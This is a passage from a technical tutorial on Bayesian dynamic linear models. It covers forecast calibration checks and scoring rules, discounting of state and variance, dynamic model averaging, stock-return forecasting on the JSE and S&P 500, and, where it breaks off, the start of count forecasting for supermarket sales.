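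### Learning V restores the coverage

If the slow forecaster estimates V from its errors, using the gamma update from the Nile case and keeping W/V at 0.001, its forecasts and errors do not change. The errors include the filter's lag behind the level as well as the noise, so the estimate of V settles at 2.57 instead of 1.

This raises the stated variance to 2.65, the actual variance of the errors. Since the errors are normal, the intervals now have the right coverage at every level, and on average they will pass every check in the previous subsection. The 95% intervals extend 3.19 either side of the forecast, 39% further than the right model's. They are wider because the level estimate is badly out of date, and the forecaster is reporting drift as noise.

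The fast forecaster can do the same with W/V at 1. The estimate of V falls to 0.60, coverage returns to 95%, and the intervals are only 7% wider than necessary.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) reduces each forecast and its outcome to one number, the predictive probability of a value no larger than the one observed. For a normal forecast this is

u_t = Φ(e_t / √Q_t)

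where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Nile's standardised error of −2.50 in 1899 gives a PIT of 0.006, meaning that the forecaster had given a flow that low or lower a probability of 0.6%.

The PIT is below 0.3 exactly when the observation is below the forecast's 30% point. If the forecast is the distribution that generates the observation, this happens with probability 0.3. The same holds for any other number between 0 and 1, so the PIT is uniform. For one-step forecasts, it is uniform whatever happened in earlier periods, so the PITs are also independent.

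Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, use a change of variables to prove that the PITs are independent and uniform if every forecast is right. The joint density of the observations is the product of the true one-step densities f_t. Moving from observations to PITs divides each factor by the forecast density p_t, so the joint density of the PITs is the product of the ratios f_t / p_t. If every forecast is right, each ratio is 1, so the joint density is also 1, as it is for independent uniform variables. They trace the transform to Rosenblatt (1952), and it goes back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. Counts need a randomised version because their cumulative distributions increase in jumps, and forecasts several steps ahead have PITs that overlap in time.

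A histogram of the PITs shows coverage at all levels together, since an outcome lies inside the central 95% interval when its PIT is between 0.025 and 0.975. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend 10 or 20 bars and explain how to read the shape:

- A U shape means that the distributions are too narrow. With ten bars, the slow filter with V = 1 puts 21% of its PITs in each outer bar and 6% in each of the two middle ones.
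- A hump means that they are too wide. The fast filter puts 5% in each outer bar and 13% in each middle one.
- A slope means that the forecasts are biased. If most PITs are above 0.5, the forecasts are too low.

With 500 forecasts, a bar that should hold 50 PITs will vary by about 7 either way by chance, so small bumps mean little.

Once V is learned, the slow filter's histogram is flat. Diebold and colleagues found the same result in a simulation of 8,000 values whose volatility rises and falls, as it does in stock returns. They estimated the overall distribution from the first 4,000 values and issued it as the forecast for each of the rest. The histogram was almost flat, although the forecasts ignored the changes in volatility. The flaw showed up in the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean, which were correlated over time.

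### Errors that follow one another

The slow filter's errors are correlated too. From the equations for e_t and d_t, the correlation between one error and the next is

(1 − A) − V/S

The correlation between successive forecast errors is zero for the right gain, 0.59 for the slow filter and −0.26 for the fast one. Learning V doesn't affect these correlations, because it doesn't change the errors. The correlation is multiplied by 1 − A for each additional period between errors, so errors ten periods apart still correlate at 0.44 in the slow filter. With 500 forecasts, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.09 in either direction, so the slow and fast filters both clearly fail this check.

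The correlation is positive whenever the true W/V exceeds A²/(1 − A), the ratio for which the gain A would be right. W therefore needs to be larger if successive errors tend to have the same sign, and smaller if their signs tend to alternate. Diebold and colleagues suggest also looking at correlations of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the PITs' deviations from their mean. Correlation in the PITs themselves suggests that the forecast mean is wrong, and correlation in the squares suggests that the variance changes in a way the model doesn't allow for.

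Some forecasters publish only intervals, so their PITs can't be computed. Christoffersen's test can still be applied because it uses only the sequence of hits and misses. If the intervals have the right coverage given everything known at the time, a miss is equally likely after a hit and after another miss. The test compares these two miss rates with a likelihood ratio like Kupiec's, and adding Kupiec's statistic to this one gives a joint test of the miss rate and independence.

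For the slow filter with V learned, an outcome misses its 95% interval 4% of the time after a hit and 24% of the time after a miss. In 500 forecasts there would be about 25 misses, about six of them directly after another miss, which gives a test statistic of about 11, well above the cutoff of 3.84. The test would usually not detect the problem in the fast filter with V learned. That filter's miss rate after a miss is 8.5%, which gives about two repeated misses in 500 forecasts, compared with one under independence. Its error correlation of −0.26 is nearly six standard errors from zero, so it is far easier to detect.

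Clustering also makes the coverage tests unreliable, because the binomial standard error assumes independent misses. If the slow filter's intervals stay at their learned width, the number of misses in 500 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 13, compared with 5 under the binomial formula. Kupiec's test could then reject the filter on one series and pass it on the next, even though its long-run coverage is correct.

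### Right on average and right each time

Intervals are marginally calibrated if their stated coverage holds on average over all forecasts, and conditionally calibrated if it also holds in each situation that the forecaster could have recognised in advance. The slow filter with V learned is only marginally calibrated. Its next 95% interval covers 98.5% of outcomes if the last error was zero, but 84% if the last outcome lay right at the edge of its interval.

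Valentin suggests sorting forecasts into three to ten groups by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately. This detects intervals that are too narrow when stated uncertainty is low and too wide when it is high. It would find nothing here, because a settled filter's intervals all have the same width. Grouping by the size of the last error would reveal the filter's miscalibration. No finite record can fully establish conditional calibration, because there are always more ways to group the forecasts than outcomes to check them with.

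Gneiting and colleagues call forecasts marginally calibrated when their average distribution matches the overall distribution of the outcomes, which is different from average coverage. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it is the true distribution of the outcome given that information. They prove that an ideal forecast has uniform PITs, however little information it uses. The right filter is ideal relative to the past of the series. Forecasts from someone who could see the level itself would be ideal relative to more information, and their intervals would need to extend only 1.96 either side.

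A forecaster can therefore have uniform and independent PITs without being the best one. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. For each day, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome around that mean with variance 1. One forecaster knows each day's mean. A second always forecasts the overall distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2, and two others see the mean but distort it in different ways. All four have nearly flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals cover between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes. Because the days are independent, checking for correlation over time doesn't distinguish the forecasters either. Their intervals differ in average width, from 3.29 for the forecaster who knows the mean to 4.65 for the one who ignores it.

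### Scores that reward both calibration and sharpness

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by issuing the distribution they really believe. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome. For a normal forecast it is

LogS = ½ ln(2πQ_t) + e_t² / (2Q_t)

The first term penalises width and the second penalises errors that are large for the stated width. The scores for a series sum to minus the log-likelihood, so the search for V and W in the Nile case was for the values that give the lowest total logarithmic score.

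The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integral also equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from F. This form is convenient when the forecast is a set of simulated values. For a normal forecast, with z = e_t / √Q_t and φ the standard normal density, it becomes

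CRPS = √Q_t [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

The CRPS has the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. It is also less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score. Under the right model, doubling an error from 5 to 10 raises the CRPS from 4.3 to 9.3 and the logarithmic score from 10.2 to 37.6.

| Filter | 95% interval | Coverage | Correlation of successive errors | Average LogS | Average CRPS |
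|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right V and W | ±2.29 | 95% | 0 | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| Slow, V = 1 | ±1.99 | 78% | 0.59 | 2.22 | 0.96 |
| Slow, V learned | ±3.19 | 95% | 0.59 | 1.91 | 0.92 |
| Fast, V = 1 | ±3.17 | 99% | −0.26 | 1.70 | 0.72 |
| Fast, V learned | ±2.45 | 95% | −0.26 | 1.64 | 0.71 |

The right model does best on both scores, and the fast filter with V = 1, which covers 99%, does better than the slow filter with V learned, which covers 95%. Getting the level right matters more here than getting the width right, and learning V improves the slow filter's CRPS only from 0.96 to 0.92.

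A model's score has to be compared with another model's. The slow filter with V learned has an average logarithmic score of 1.91, the same as it would have if it were correct, so a forecaster who didn't try another W would see nothing unusual. The ranking of wrong models also depends on the scoring rule. Diebold and colleagues show that no ranking of two wrong forecasts can suit every user, because users lose money in different ways. But the true distribution is at least as good as any other for all of them.

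### Dawid's two arguments

Philip Dawid provided much of the theory behind these checks. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets at those probabilities is sure to lose them money.

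The theorem also applies to any subset of days, provided that the decision to include each day uses only what was known the day before. If the subset is infinite, the forecaster must give probability one to the event that the share of successes on those days approaches the average probability stated for them. The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each outcome minus its forecast probability has mean zero given the past, so the average discrepancy shrinks to zero. The periods just after a miss are a permitted subset, so Christoffersen's test checks one consequence of the theorem.

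The condition about learning outcomes matters because, without this feedback, a coherent forecaster facing a set of interchangeable events expects to be calibrated only if they regard those events as independent (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*).

This certainty exists only inside the forecaster's model. The slow forecaster with V = 1 is coherent and sure of 95% coverage, but its coverage is 78%. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, noted that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is also coherent. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior can guarantee calibration, because for any forecaster one can construct a world in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. In Oakes's example, the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecaster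 says 30%, and 30% whenever the forecaster says 70%.

Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence. A sensible forecaster knows that miscalibration is possible, but a coherent one must give it probability zero and can never correct for it, however bad the record gets. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a statistical system bought from someone else, and modify or replace them when the outcomes contradict them. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts. Kadane objected that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a statement about the long run, and that Dawid was vague about how much evidence should be enough. In the tests above, that amount is set by convention, through a chosen rate of false alarms.

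Dawid also described a case where the theorem's conclusion holds in reality. If the forecaster's family of models contains the true one, and the prior gives every member some weight, the forecasts become calibrated under mild conditions. For this series, a grid of (V, W) pairs like the one described for the Nile would work if it included values close to the truth. Learning V with the ratio fixed at 0.001 would not work, because no value of V makes that model right.

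Dawid's second argument is that an assessor may judge a forecaster only on the sequence of forecasts and outcomes. He presented this prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984). *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states the weak form of the principle, that a criterion may depend on the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts actually issued. The criterion therefore can't depend on what the forecaster would have said if the data had turned out differently, or on whether the forecasts come from a DLM or an expert's hunch. Coverage, PITs and scores all meet this requirement.

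The approach also rules out using an observation in its own forecast. The Nile check broke this rule because V and W were estimated from all 100 flows. The tutorial *Prequential Analysis* adds that leave-one-out cross-validation still allows two observations to contribute to each other's forecasts, whereas forecasting forward in time does not.

### Simulated markets and real ones

A study of election betting illustrates what checks on simulated and real data can each establish. In *Adapting Pairs Trading to Gambling Markets*, Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2026) modelled the odds on the two main candidates in US presidential elections, recorded every five minutes on the Betfair exchange. They converted each candidate's odds into an implied probability and added the two. The sum is usually a little below one, because bettors give other candidates some chance. In their model, a hidden level is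 pulled back towards a slowly moving mean, and the observed sum is that level plus noise. This is a DLM with G below 1 and a known shift added each period, so a Kalman filter gives the forecasts. The prediction intervals are one-sided, with an upper bound that should exceed the next value 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues first simulated 1,000 series from the model, estimated the parameters from the first 500 values of each and forecast the other 500 one step at a time. The bound held for 94.8% of the values. This simulation tests the formulas and the code, and shows how much coverage falls when the forecaster has to estimate the parameters. It cannot show whether the bound holds for real bettors. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the guide to the statistical program Stan, explains that when the simulated values come from the same model as the intervals, correct coverage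 follows from the mathematics, so a failure would mean an error in the calculation.

On the 2020 market data the bound held 95.2% of the time. This figure tests the model against real data, and the sample is large. Even counting only the 4,135 observations at which the odds had moved, the binomial standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. But the figure measures only average coverage, at one level and on one side. In the 2024 market, coverage was 95.1%, yet the standardised errors were clearly non-normal and successive errors had a substantial negative correlation. The 2024 result resembles that of the fast filter with V learned, where average coverage is good but the errors are still partly predictable.

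An earlier draft of the study assumed that each noisy odds value depended only on the one before, which gave a wrong likelihood. The team switched to the Kalman filter after working through the method with a language model. The closest equivalent mistake on this section's series is to forecast that the next value will equal the latest, which means using a gain of 1. With the variance learned from the errors, this forecast's intervals also cover 95% of outcomes, so coverage alone would not reveal the mistake. But the intervals are 24% wider than the correct model's, and successive errors correlate at −0.48.

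The 2020 figure also leaves out 2 to 6 October, when Donald Trump had COVID-19 and the combined probability fell sharply before recovering. Removing those days is reasonable for studying how the market normally behaves, but a forecaster on 1 October could not have known to remove them.

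## Stock returns: changing variance and intervals of the wrong shape

A share's average daily return is close to zero and very hard to predict, so a forecaster can do little to improve the centre of an interval. The width matters more because the variance of returns changes a great deal. A share that moves by 1% on a typical day in a calm month may move by 5% in a crisis. Beckmann and Schüssler (2014) found that allowing the variance to change made forecast distributions for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, more accurate and more profitable to invest on, whereas economic predictors helped only within very limited periods. A DLM for returns therefore needs an observation variance that can change over time, as well as a changing state.

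### Discounting the state

With ten regression coefficients, the evolution variance W is a matrix with 55 separate variances and covariances, and a forecaster rarely knows any of them. State discounting replaces them with the discount factor δ:

R_t = G_t C_{t−1} G_t′ / δ

This is the same as setting W_t to (1 − δ)/δ times G_t C_{t−1} G_t′. With δ = 0.95, the variance of every coefficient grows by about 5% between one observation and the next. Durham University's lecture notes *Discounting* give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for δ.

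The inverse of the variance, called the precision, makes it easier to see why this amounts to forgetting. If the coefficients change only by drift and V is known, the precision after each observation is

C_t⁻¹ = δ C_{t−1}⁻¹ + F_t F_t′ / V

With each new observation, the model multiplies the earlier information by δ and then adds the new information. An observation from i periods ago therefore has weight δ^i. The weights add up to 1/(1 − δ), so the model uses the equivalent of about 100 observations if δ is 0.99 and about 20 if it is 0.95. The estimated coefficients are those of a regression that gives recent data more weight.

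In a model with only a level, the posterior precision P settles where P = δP + 1/V, so the posterior variance is (1 − δ)V. This variance also equals the gain times V, so the steady gain is 1 − δ. Discounting a level is therefore exponential smoothing, as in the settled Nile filter, where δ is 0.733 and the memory is less than four years.

Discounting can make intervals too wide in forecasts several steps ahead, because dividing by δ once for every future period makes the variance grow exponentially. For the Nile in 1980, ten years after the last flow, this would give an interval of ±636 instead of ±360. Durham University recommends calculating W once, for the first step, and adding the same amount for every later step.

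Discounting also increases the uncertainty about coefficients even when the data contain no new information about them. If the shop with the price promotions used δ = 0.95 and ran no promotion for a year, the variance of its estimated promotion effect would grow about 14-fold. Block discounting reduces the problem by giving each group of coefficients its own discount factor, so the shop could use 0.99 for the promotion effect and 0.95 for normal sales.

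### Discounting the observation variance

The same idea works for V. In the Nile case, a count n and a sum d stored what the errors had revealed about a constant V. To let V change, the forecaster shrinks both by a second discount factor, β, before adding the new error:

n_t = β n_{t−1} + 1

d_t = β d_{t−1} + e_t² / Q*_t

As before, Q*_t is the forecast variance divided by V, and the estimate of V is S_t = d_t / n_t. The forecast distribution is Student-t with βn_{t−1} degrees of freedom. Setting β to 1 gives the constant-variance model.

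This rule follows from a model of how the variance changes. Each period, the precision 1/V is multiplied by a random number from a beta distribution and divided by β. On average the precision stays the same, but the forecaster becomes less sure of it. The beta distribution's parameters are set so that the precision still has a gamma distribution afterwards, which keeps the update exact.

In the long run n settles at 1/(1 − β), and each new squared error has a weight of 1 − β in the estimate. Kyakutwika and Bartlett (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns on the JSE*, used β = 0.922 for shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE). This gives a memory of about 13 trading days and a forecast with about 12 degrees of freedom.

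Suppose a share's daily returns have had a standard deviation of 1.5% for a long time, and their mean is known to be zero. With β = 0.922, a turbulent week changes the intervals as follows.

| Day | 95% interval | Return | Estimated standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | ±3.3% | −4% | 1.8% |
| Tuesday | ±4.0% | +3% | 1.9% |
| Wednesday | ±4.2% | −6% | 2.5% |
| Thursday | ±5.5% | +5% | 2.8% |
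| Friday | ±6.1% | −3% | 2.8% |

The interval for the following Monday is ±6.1%, nearly twice as wide as a week earlier. With a constant variance estimated from two years of data, the interval would have widened only from ±2.9% to ±3.1%. If the market then returned to normal, the discounted interval would still be about ±4.0% after 20 trading days.

The interval widens only after turbulence has begun, so the returns on Monday and Wednesday fall outside it. A smaller β would widen the interval faster after Monday, but it would also make the width fluctuate more in calm periods, when a single quiet or busy day is weak evidence of the true variance.

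### Choosing discount factors and predictors

A forecaster can choose δ and β by running the filter with several values and comparing the cumulative predictive density for each. This density is the likelihood used to estimate V and W for the Nile. Its logarithm is the total logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

In the Johannesburg study, each share's return depends on a level of its own and on the same-day return of one other share. The level and the link to the other share have separate discount factors. Kyakutwika and Bartlett compared values for the link over 506 trading days in 2017 and 2018. The table shows how far the log density for each value fell short of the best one for that share:

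| Discount factor for the link | Shortfall, Standard Bank | Shortfall, MTN Group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.859 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.894 | 0 (best) | 7 |
| 0.929 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.964 | 24 | 0 (best) |
| 0.999 | 91 | 5 |

For Standard Bank, the best value beats 0.999 by 91 units, so its density for the actual return was about 20% higher on a typical day. An almost fixed link is clearly wrong for this share. For MTN, a telephone company, the difference is only 5 units. The researchers averaged the best values over all 40 shares and used the result, 0.953, for every share. They chose 0.993 for the level and 0.922 for β in the same way, varying one factor while holding the other two fixed. A joint search could have found a better combination.

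The same score can compare sets of predictors. Zhao, Xie and West (2015) used it in *Dynamic Dependence Networks* to compare models of 13 daily series of currencies, commodities and stock indices. The models differed in their discount factors, how many past returns they included, and which other series they used as predictors.

Kyakutwika and Bartlett chose the linked share more simply, by regressing each share on all 39 others over 2014 to 2016 and keeping the one with the largest coefficient at the end. This paired the bank FirstRand with Standard Bank and the mining company Glencore with Anglo American, but it paired Anglo American with Clicks, a retailer. Choosing by the size of the coefficient is questionable, because a share that moves little needs a large coefficient to explain the same movement in another.

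Cumulative predictive density scores only forecasts one step ahead, and a model that does well on those "may be hopeless for multi-step ahead forecasting" (Lavine, Lindon and West, 2021). *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, the paper quoted here, replaces the one-step density with a score for whatever the forecaster needs, such as the density of the whole path over the coming year, and weights each model by the exponential of its score.

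### Averaging models with weights that fade

Choosing one model for good assumes that the best predictors stay the same. Dynamic model averaging keeps many models running side by side and gives each a weight that depends mostly on its recent forecasts. Let π_{t−1,k} be the weight of model k after period t − 1, and let p_k(y_t) be the density that model k gave in advance to the observation y_t. The new weight comes from two steps:

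1. Raise every old weight to the power α, a number slightly below 1, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This moves the weights a little closer together.
2. Multiply each by p_k(y_t) and rescale again.

Applying the steps repeatedly makes the weight of model k proportional to

p_k(y_t) × p_k(y_{t−1})^α × p_k(y_{t−2})^(α²) × …

if all models start with equal weights. Performance i periods ago therefore counts α^i as much as today's. With α = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian model averaging, in which old performance never fades.

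Suppose that model A gives the outcome a density 5% higher than model B does every day for 1,000 days, and then B's density becomes 5% higher than A's. Without forgetting, B would take another 1,000 days to catch up. With α = 0.99, the odds in favor of A never exceed about 131 to 1, and B catches up after 69 days.

Lavine and colleagues trace discounted model weights to West and Harrison's 1989 book. The method became widely known as dynamic model averaging in 2010, when Raftery, Kárný and Ettler applied it to a steelworks problem in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*. A cold rolling mill thins a metal strip by squeezing it between rollers. The operators need to know the strip's thickness as it leaves the rollers, but the gauge measures it about a metre further on. The mill takes a reading every 4 centimetres, so at a strip speed of one metre per second,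 each calculation must finish within 40 milliseconds.

Raftery and colleagues knew the physics of the mill but had little idea how the regression coefficients would drift or when the best model would change. A full description of switches among K models needs a table of K² probabilities. The single number α replaces that table, just as a discount factor replaces W. They tested the method on 19,058 readings from one strip:

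- With three candidate models, the weights quickly settled on the best one, and the average did slightly better than that model alone.
- With 17 models, covering different combinations of inputs, the average beat the best physical model at the start of the strip, when thickness was hardest to control. Afterwards the two did about equally well.

Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied the method to quarterly US inflation from 1960 to 2008. Including or leaving out each of 14 possible predictors gave 16,384 combinations, each a regression with discounted coefficients. They estimated the observation variance with an exponentially weighted average of squared errors, which weights the past as β does but leaves each model's forecast distribution normal.

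The best predictors changed over time. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the interest rate on Treasury bills was useful in the 1970s but dropped out abruptly around 1980. A survey of households' inflation expectations became the dominant predictor after the mid-1980s. The average model rarely used more than three predictors. The table shows the total log predictive density for one-quarter-ahead forecasts of inflation, as measured by the GDP deflator. The discount factor in each row applies to both the coefficients and the model weights.

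| Method | Discount factor | Log density |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model with the highest weight | 0.95 | −37.0 |
| Use the model with the highest weight | 0.99 | −43.3 |
| Average all models | 0.99 | −45.6 |
| Average all models, no forgetting | 1 | −49.9 |
| Average all models | 0.95 | −59.0 |
| One model with every predictor | 0.99 | −66.0 |

Forgetting helped, but the fastest forgetting worked best for selection and poorly for averaging. This may be because a small α makes the models' weights more equal, so thousands of weak models still affect the average. Koop and Korobilis fixed both factors in advance, because trying a grid of values would have multiplied an already heavy computation. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known that selection with a factor of 0.95 would do best.

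They also compared the method's average absolute errors with those of the Federal Reserve staff. With both factors at 0.99, averaging beat the staff by 12% one quarter ahead, but the staff were about 10% better a year ahead. With 0.95, averaging did about as well as the staff a year ahead.

### One model for each share

An investor who holds many shares also needs to know how they move together. The 401 series in one study of the S&P 500 form 80,200 pairs, far too many to estimate separately from recent data. Gruber and West (2016), in *GPU-Accelerated Bayesian Learning and Forecasting in Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Linear Models*, proposed a simultaneous graphical DLM. Each share has its own DLM, which includes the same-day returns of a few other shares, called its simultaneous parents:

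y_jt = φ_jt + Σ_h γ_jht y_ht + ν_jt

φ_jt is the level of share j, and the sum runs over its parents. The noise terms ν_jt are independent across shares, so all the dependence comes from the coefficients γ.

The links work in both directions. Suppose that two banks are each other's parents, with coefficients of 0.5. News that directly adds 1% to the first bank's return raises the second bank's, which feeds back to the first. Solving the two equations gives a total rise of 1.33% for the first bank and 0.67% for the second. For all the shares together, the solution is

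y_t = (I − Γ_t)⁻¹ (φ_t + ν_t)

where Γ_t is the matrix of coefficients, which is mostly zeros.

Because each return helps explain others, updating every DLM separately gives only an approximate posterior. The exact posterior is the product of the separate posteriors multiplied by the determinant of I − Γ_t, which is 0.75 for the two banks. Gruber and West draw a sample from the separate posteriors and weight each draw by its determinant. They then find the set of separate posteriors closest to the weighted sample, so that each share can start the next day with its own prior.

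In a follow-up study, *Bayesian Forecasting & Scalable Multivariate Volatility Analysis Using Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Models*, Gruber and West (2016) forecast 401 S&P 500 series from 2003 to 2014. A full daily cycle took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. They revised each share's parents as the market changed, phasing new ones in and old ones out over several days. They did not try to find the true parents, because many sets of similar shares would give practically the same forecasts. *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling* (2024) extends the method to missing data and to forecasts of what would have happened without an intervention.

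### The Johannesburg results

Kyakutwika and Bartlett applied the first version of this model to 40 of the 100 largest companies on the JSE. They used daily returns from January 2014 to June 2022, measured as changes in the logarithm of the closing price. They chose the parents and discount factors using the data up to the end of 2018, then forecast the remaining 873 days one at a time, with one fixed parent for each share.

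The test period includes the crash of March 2020. The 2,000 weighted draws were normally equivalent to more than 1,900 independent ones, but to only about 1,325 during the crash, so the link between the separate models and the joint one was least accurate when the market was most turbulent. Gruber and West had found that similar measures of strain in their S&P 500 model rose before a standard index of financial stress did.

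For eight of the shares, the researchers compared the forecasts with those of a DLM that ignored all other shares. The errors were almost identical. Standard Bank's root mean square error, for example, was 0.02341 with the links and 0.02346 without them. The researchers had expected the linked model to be more accurate, and they suggest updating the parents over time. But the links could hardly have helped much, because a parent's return is still unknown when the forecast is made the day before. The links mainly describe how returns move together, which matters much more for a portfolio than for the centre of one share's forecast.

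*Bayesian Forecasting of Stock Returns using Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Linear Models* (Kyakutwika, 2022), the thesis behind the study, compares the intervals' coverage with the figures from Gruber and West's first paper. The table's last column shows what normal intervals would cover if the outcomes had a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance as the forecasts.

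| Nominal coverage | Johannesburg, 40 shares | Gruber and West, 400 S&P 500 shares | Student-t outcomes, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 26.5% | 27.2% | 26.2% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Coverage in the two studies differs by at most a percentage point at each level, although the studies use different markets and different numbers of shares. In both, the intervals contain too many returns at every level up to 95% and too few at 99%. Most individual shares in Johannesburg follow this pattern. For example, MTN's 50% intervals contained 63.0% of its returns and its 99% intervals contained 97.7%. Glencore's coverage was closer to the stated levels, at 58.2% and 99.2%.

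Adding parents raised coverage at every level. With five parents for each share, the 50% intervals covered 62.0% and the 99% intervals 98.6%. Kyakutwika and Bartlett concluded that one parent was best, and the errors for the three shares they checked support this.

They call the coverage tolerable and argue that covering too much is better than covering too little. That is reasonable at the 95% level, but a 50% interval that contains 60% of outcomes is wrong by ten percentage points. An investor who relied on it would overestimate the number of days on which a share moves by more than a given amount.

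### Why a check at 95% misses the fault

The pattern fits returns with heavy tails, meaning that very large moves are more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance. A few extreme days account for much of the variance, so typical moves are smaller than under the normal distribution. Normal intervals are then too wide at low coverage levels and too narrow at high ones. At some level in between the width is right, and for a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom that level is almost exactly 95%.

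For a share with a standard deviation of 2% a day, the correct and the normal intervals would be:

| Level | Normal interval | Student-t interval, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.3% | ±1.0% |
| 95% | ±3.9% | ±3.9% |
| 99% | ±5.2% | ±6.5% |

Checking only the 95% intervals would not reveal the problem. The 99% intervals missed 1.6% of the Johannesburg returns instead of the expected 1%, and the relative error grows at higher levels. If returns follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a normal 99.9% interval would miss nearly 1% of them, about ten times the stated rate.

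Tests also have the least power at the 99% level. With 873 forecasts for a single share, a miss rate of 1.6% means about 14 misses where 9 are expected, and Kupiec's test does not reject 99% coverage. At the 50% level, coverage of 60.4% is about six standard errors too high. The 40 shares together provide more evidence, but less than 40 times as much, because their extreme returns tend to fall on the same days.

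A histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) would show the fault but could mislead about its cause. With ten bars, normal forecasts for these Student-t outcomes would put 7% of the PITs in each outer bar and 13% in each of the two middle ones. Such a hump usually means the intervals are too wide, but narrowing all of them would make the 99% intervals miss even more often. The excess of extreme outcomes is visible only in the outermost 1% or so at each end, so detecting it requires much finer bars or a separate count of the tails.

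Part of the fault lies in how Kyakutwika and Bartlett calculated the intervals:

ŷ_jt ± z √Σ_jj,t √(1 + 1/K)

ŷ_jt is the forecast, z is the normal multiplier, such as 1.96 for 95%, and K is the number of simulated draws, 2,000. Σ_jj,t is the variance of the share's return when the coefficients and the noise variances are known. The formula therefore assumes that the return is normal and that its variance is known exactly. It also leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients, since the factor with K allows only for simulation error and widens the interval by just 0.025%.

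The model makes none of these simplifications. Its forecasts have Student-t tails because the variance is uncertain, and the 2,000 simulated returns for each day include that uncertainty. The researchers could have used the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated returns as the ends of a 95% interval.

That would probably have removed only part of the error. With β = 0.922 the model's tails have about 12 degrees of freedom. If returns followed such a distribution, normal intervals with the same variance would cover about 53% at the 50% level, far less than the observed 60%. Most of the excess must have another cause. Returns may have heavier tails than the model allows, even when its variance is right. The variance estimate may also lag behind the market, which would leave intervals too narrow when a crisis begins and too wide after it ends. Correlation over time in the squared deviations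 of the PITs would be evidence of such a lag, which averages over the whole test period can't distinguish from heavy tails.

Lowering β would make the tails heavier, but it is a poor remedy because it also shortens the model's memory. The degrees of freedom settle at β/(1 − β), so 4 degrees of freedom require β = 0.8. The model would then estimate the variance from about the last five days, and the intervals would swing widely from week to week. The data seem to call for heavy tails and a fairly long memory, but β controls both how heavy the tails are and how fast the variance can change. A forecaster can separate the two by giving the noise ν_jt its own Student-t distribution, with the degrees of freedom estimated from past returns. Each day's posterior then has to be simulated or approximated, because the exact update no longer applies.

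## Supermarket sales: forecasting counts

In *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, Lindsay Berry and Mike West forecast daily sales of pasta in one US store. One slow-selling item averaged 0.9 packets a day, with a variance of 1.8, and sold none on 52% of days. A normal forecast with that mean and variance has a 95% interval from −1.7 to 3.5 packets and puts 25% of its probability below zero. Rounded to whole packets, it gives a 23% chance of no sales, less than half the observed share.

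Taking logarithms helps when counts are large, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and log(1 + y) still leaves half the data at a single value. King and Kowal (*Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*, 2021) point out that transformations alone work badly for low counts. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (*Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, 2012) argue that forecasts for low-volume products need a distribution made for counts.

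The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent purchases arriving at a rate of μ per day. The probability of selling y packets is μ^y e^(−μ) / y!, and the variance equals the mean, so intervals widen on busy days without a separate V. Relative to the mean, the noise is large for slow sellers, with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean at 100 packets a day, 33% at 9 and 105% at 0.9. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, treat this noise as a limit on sharpness that retail forecasters often cannot beat, so a large average error may only mean that the item sells slowly.

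### Updating the coefficients from a count

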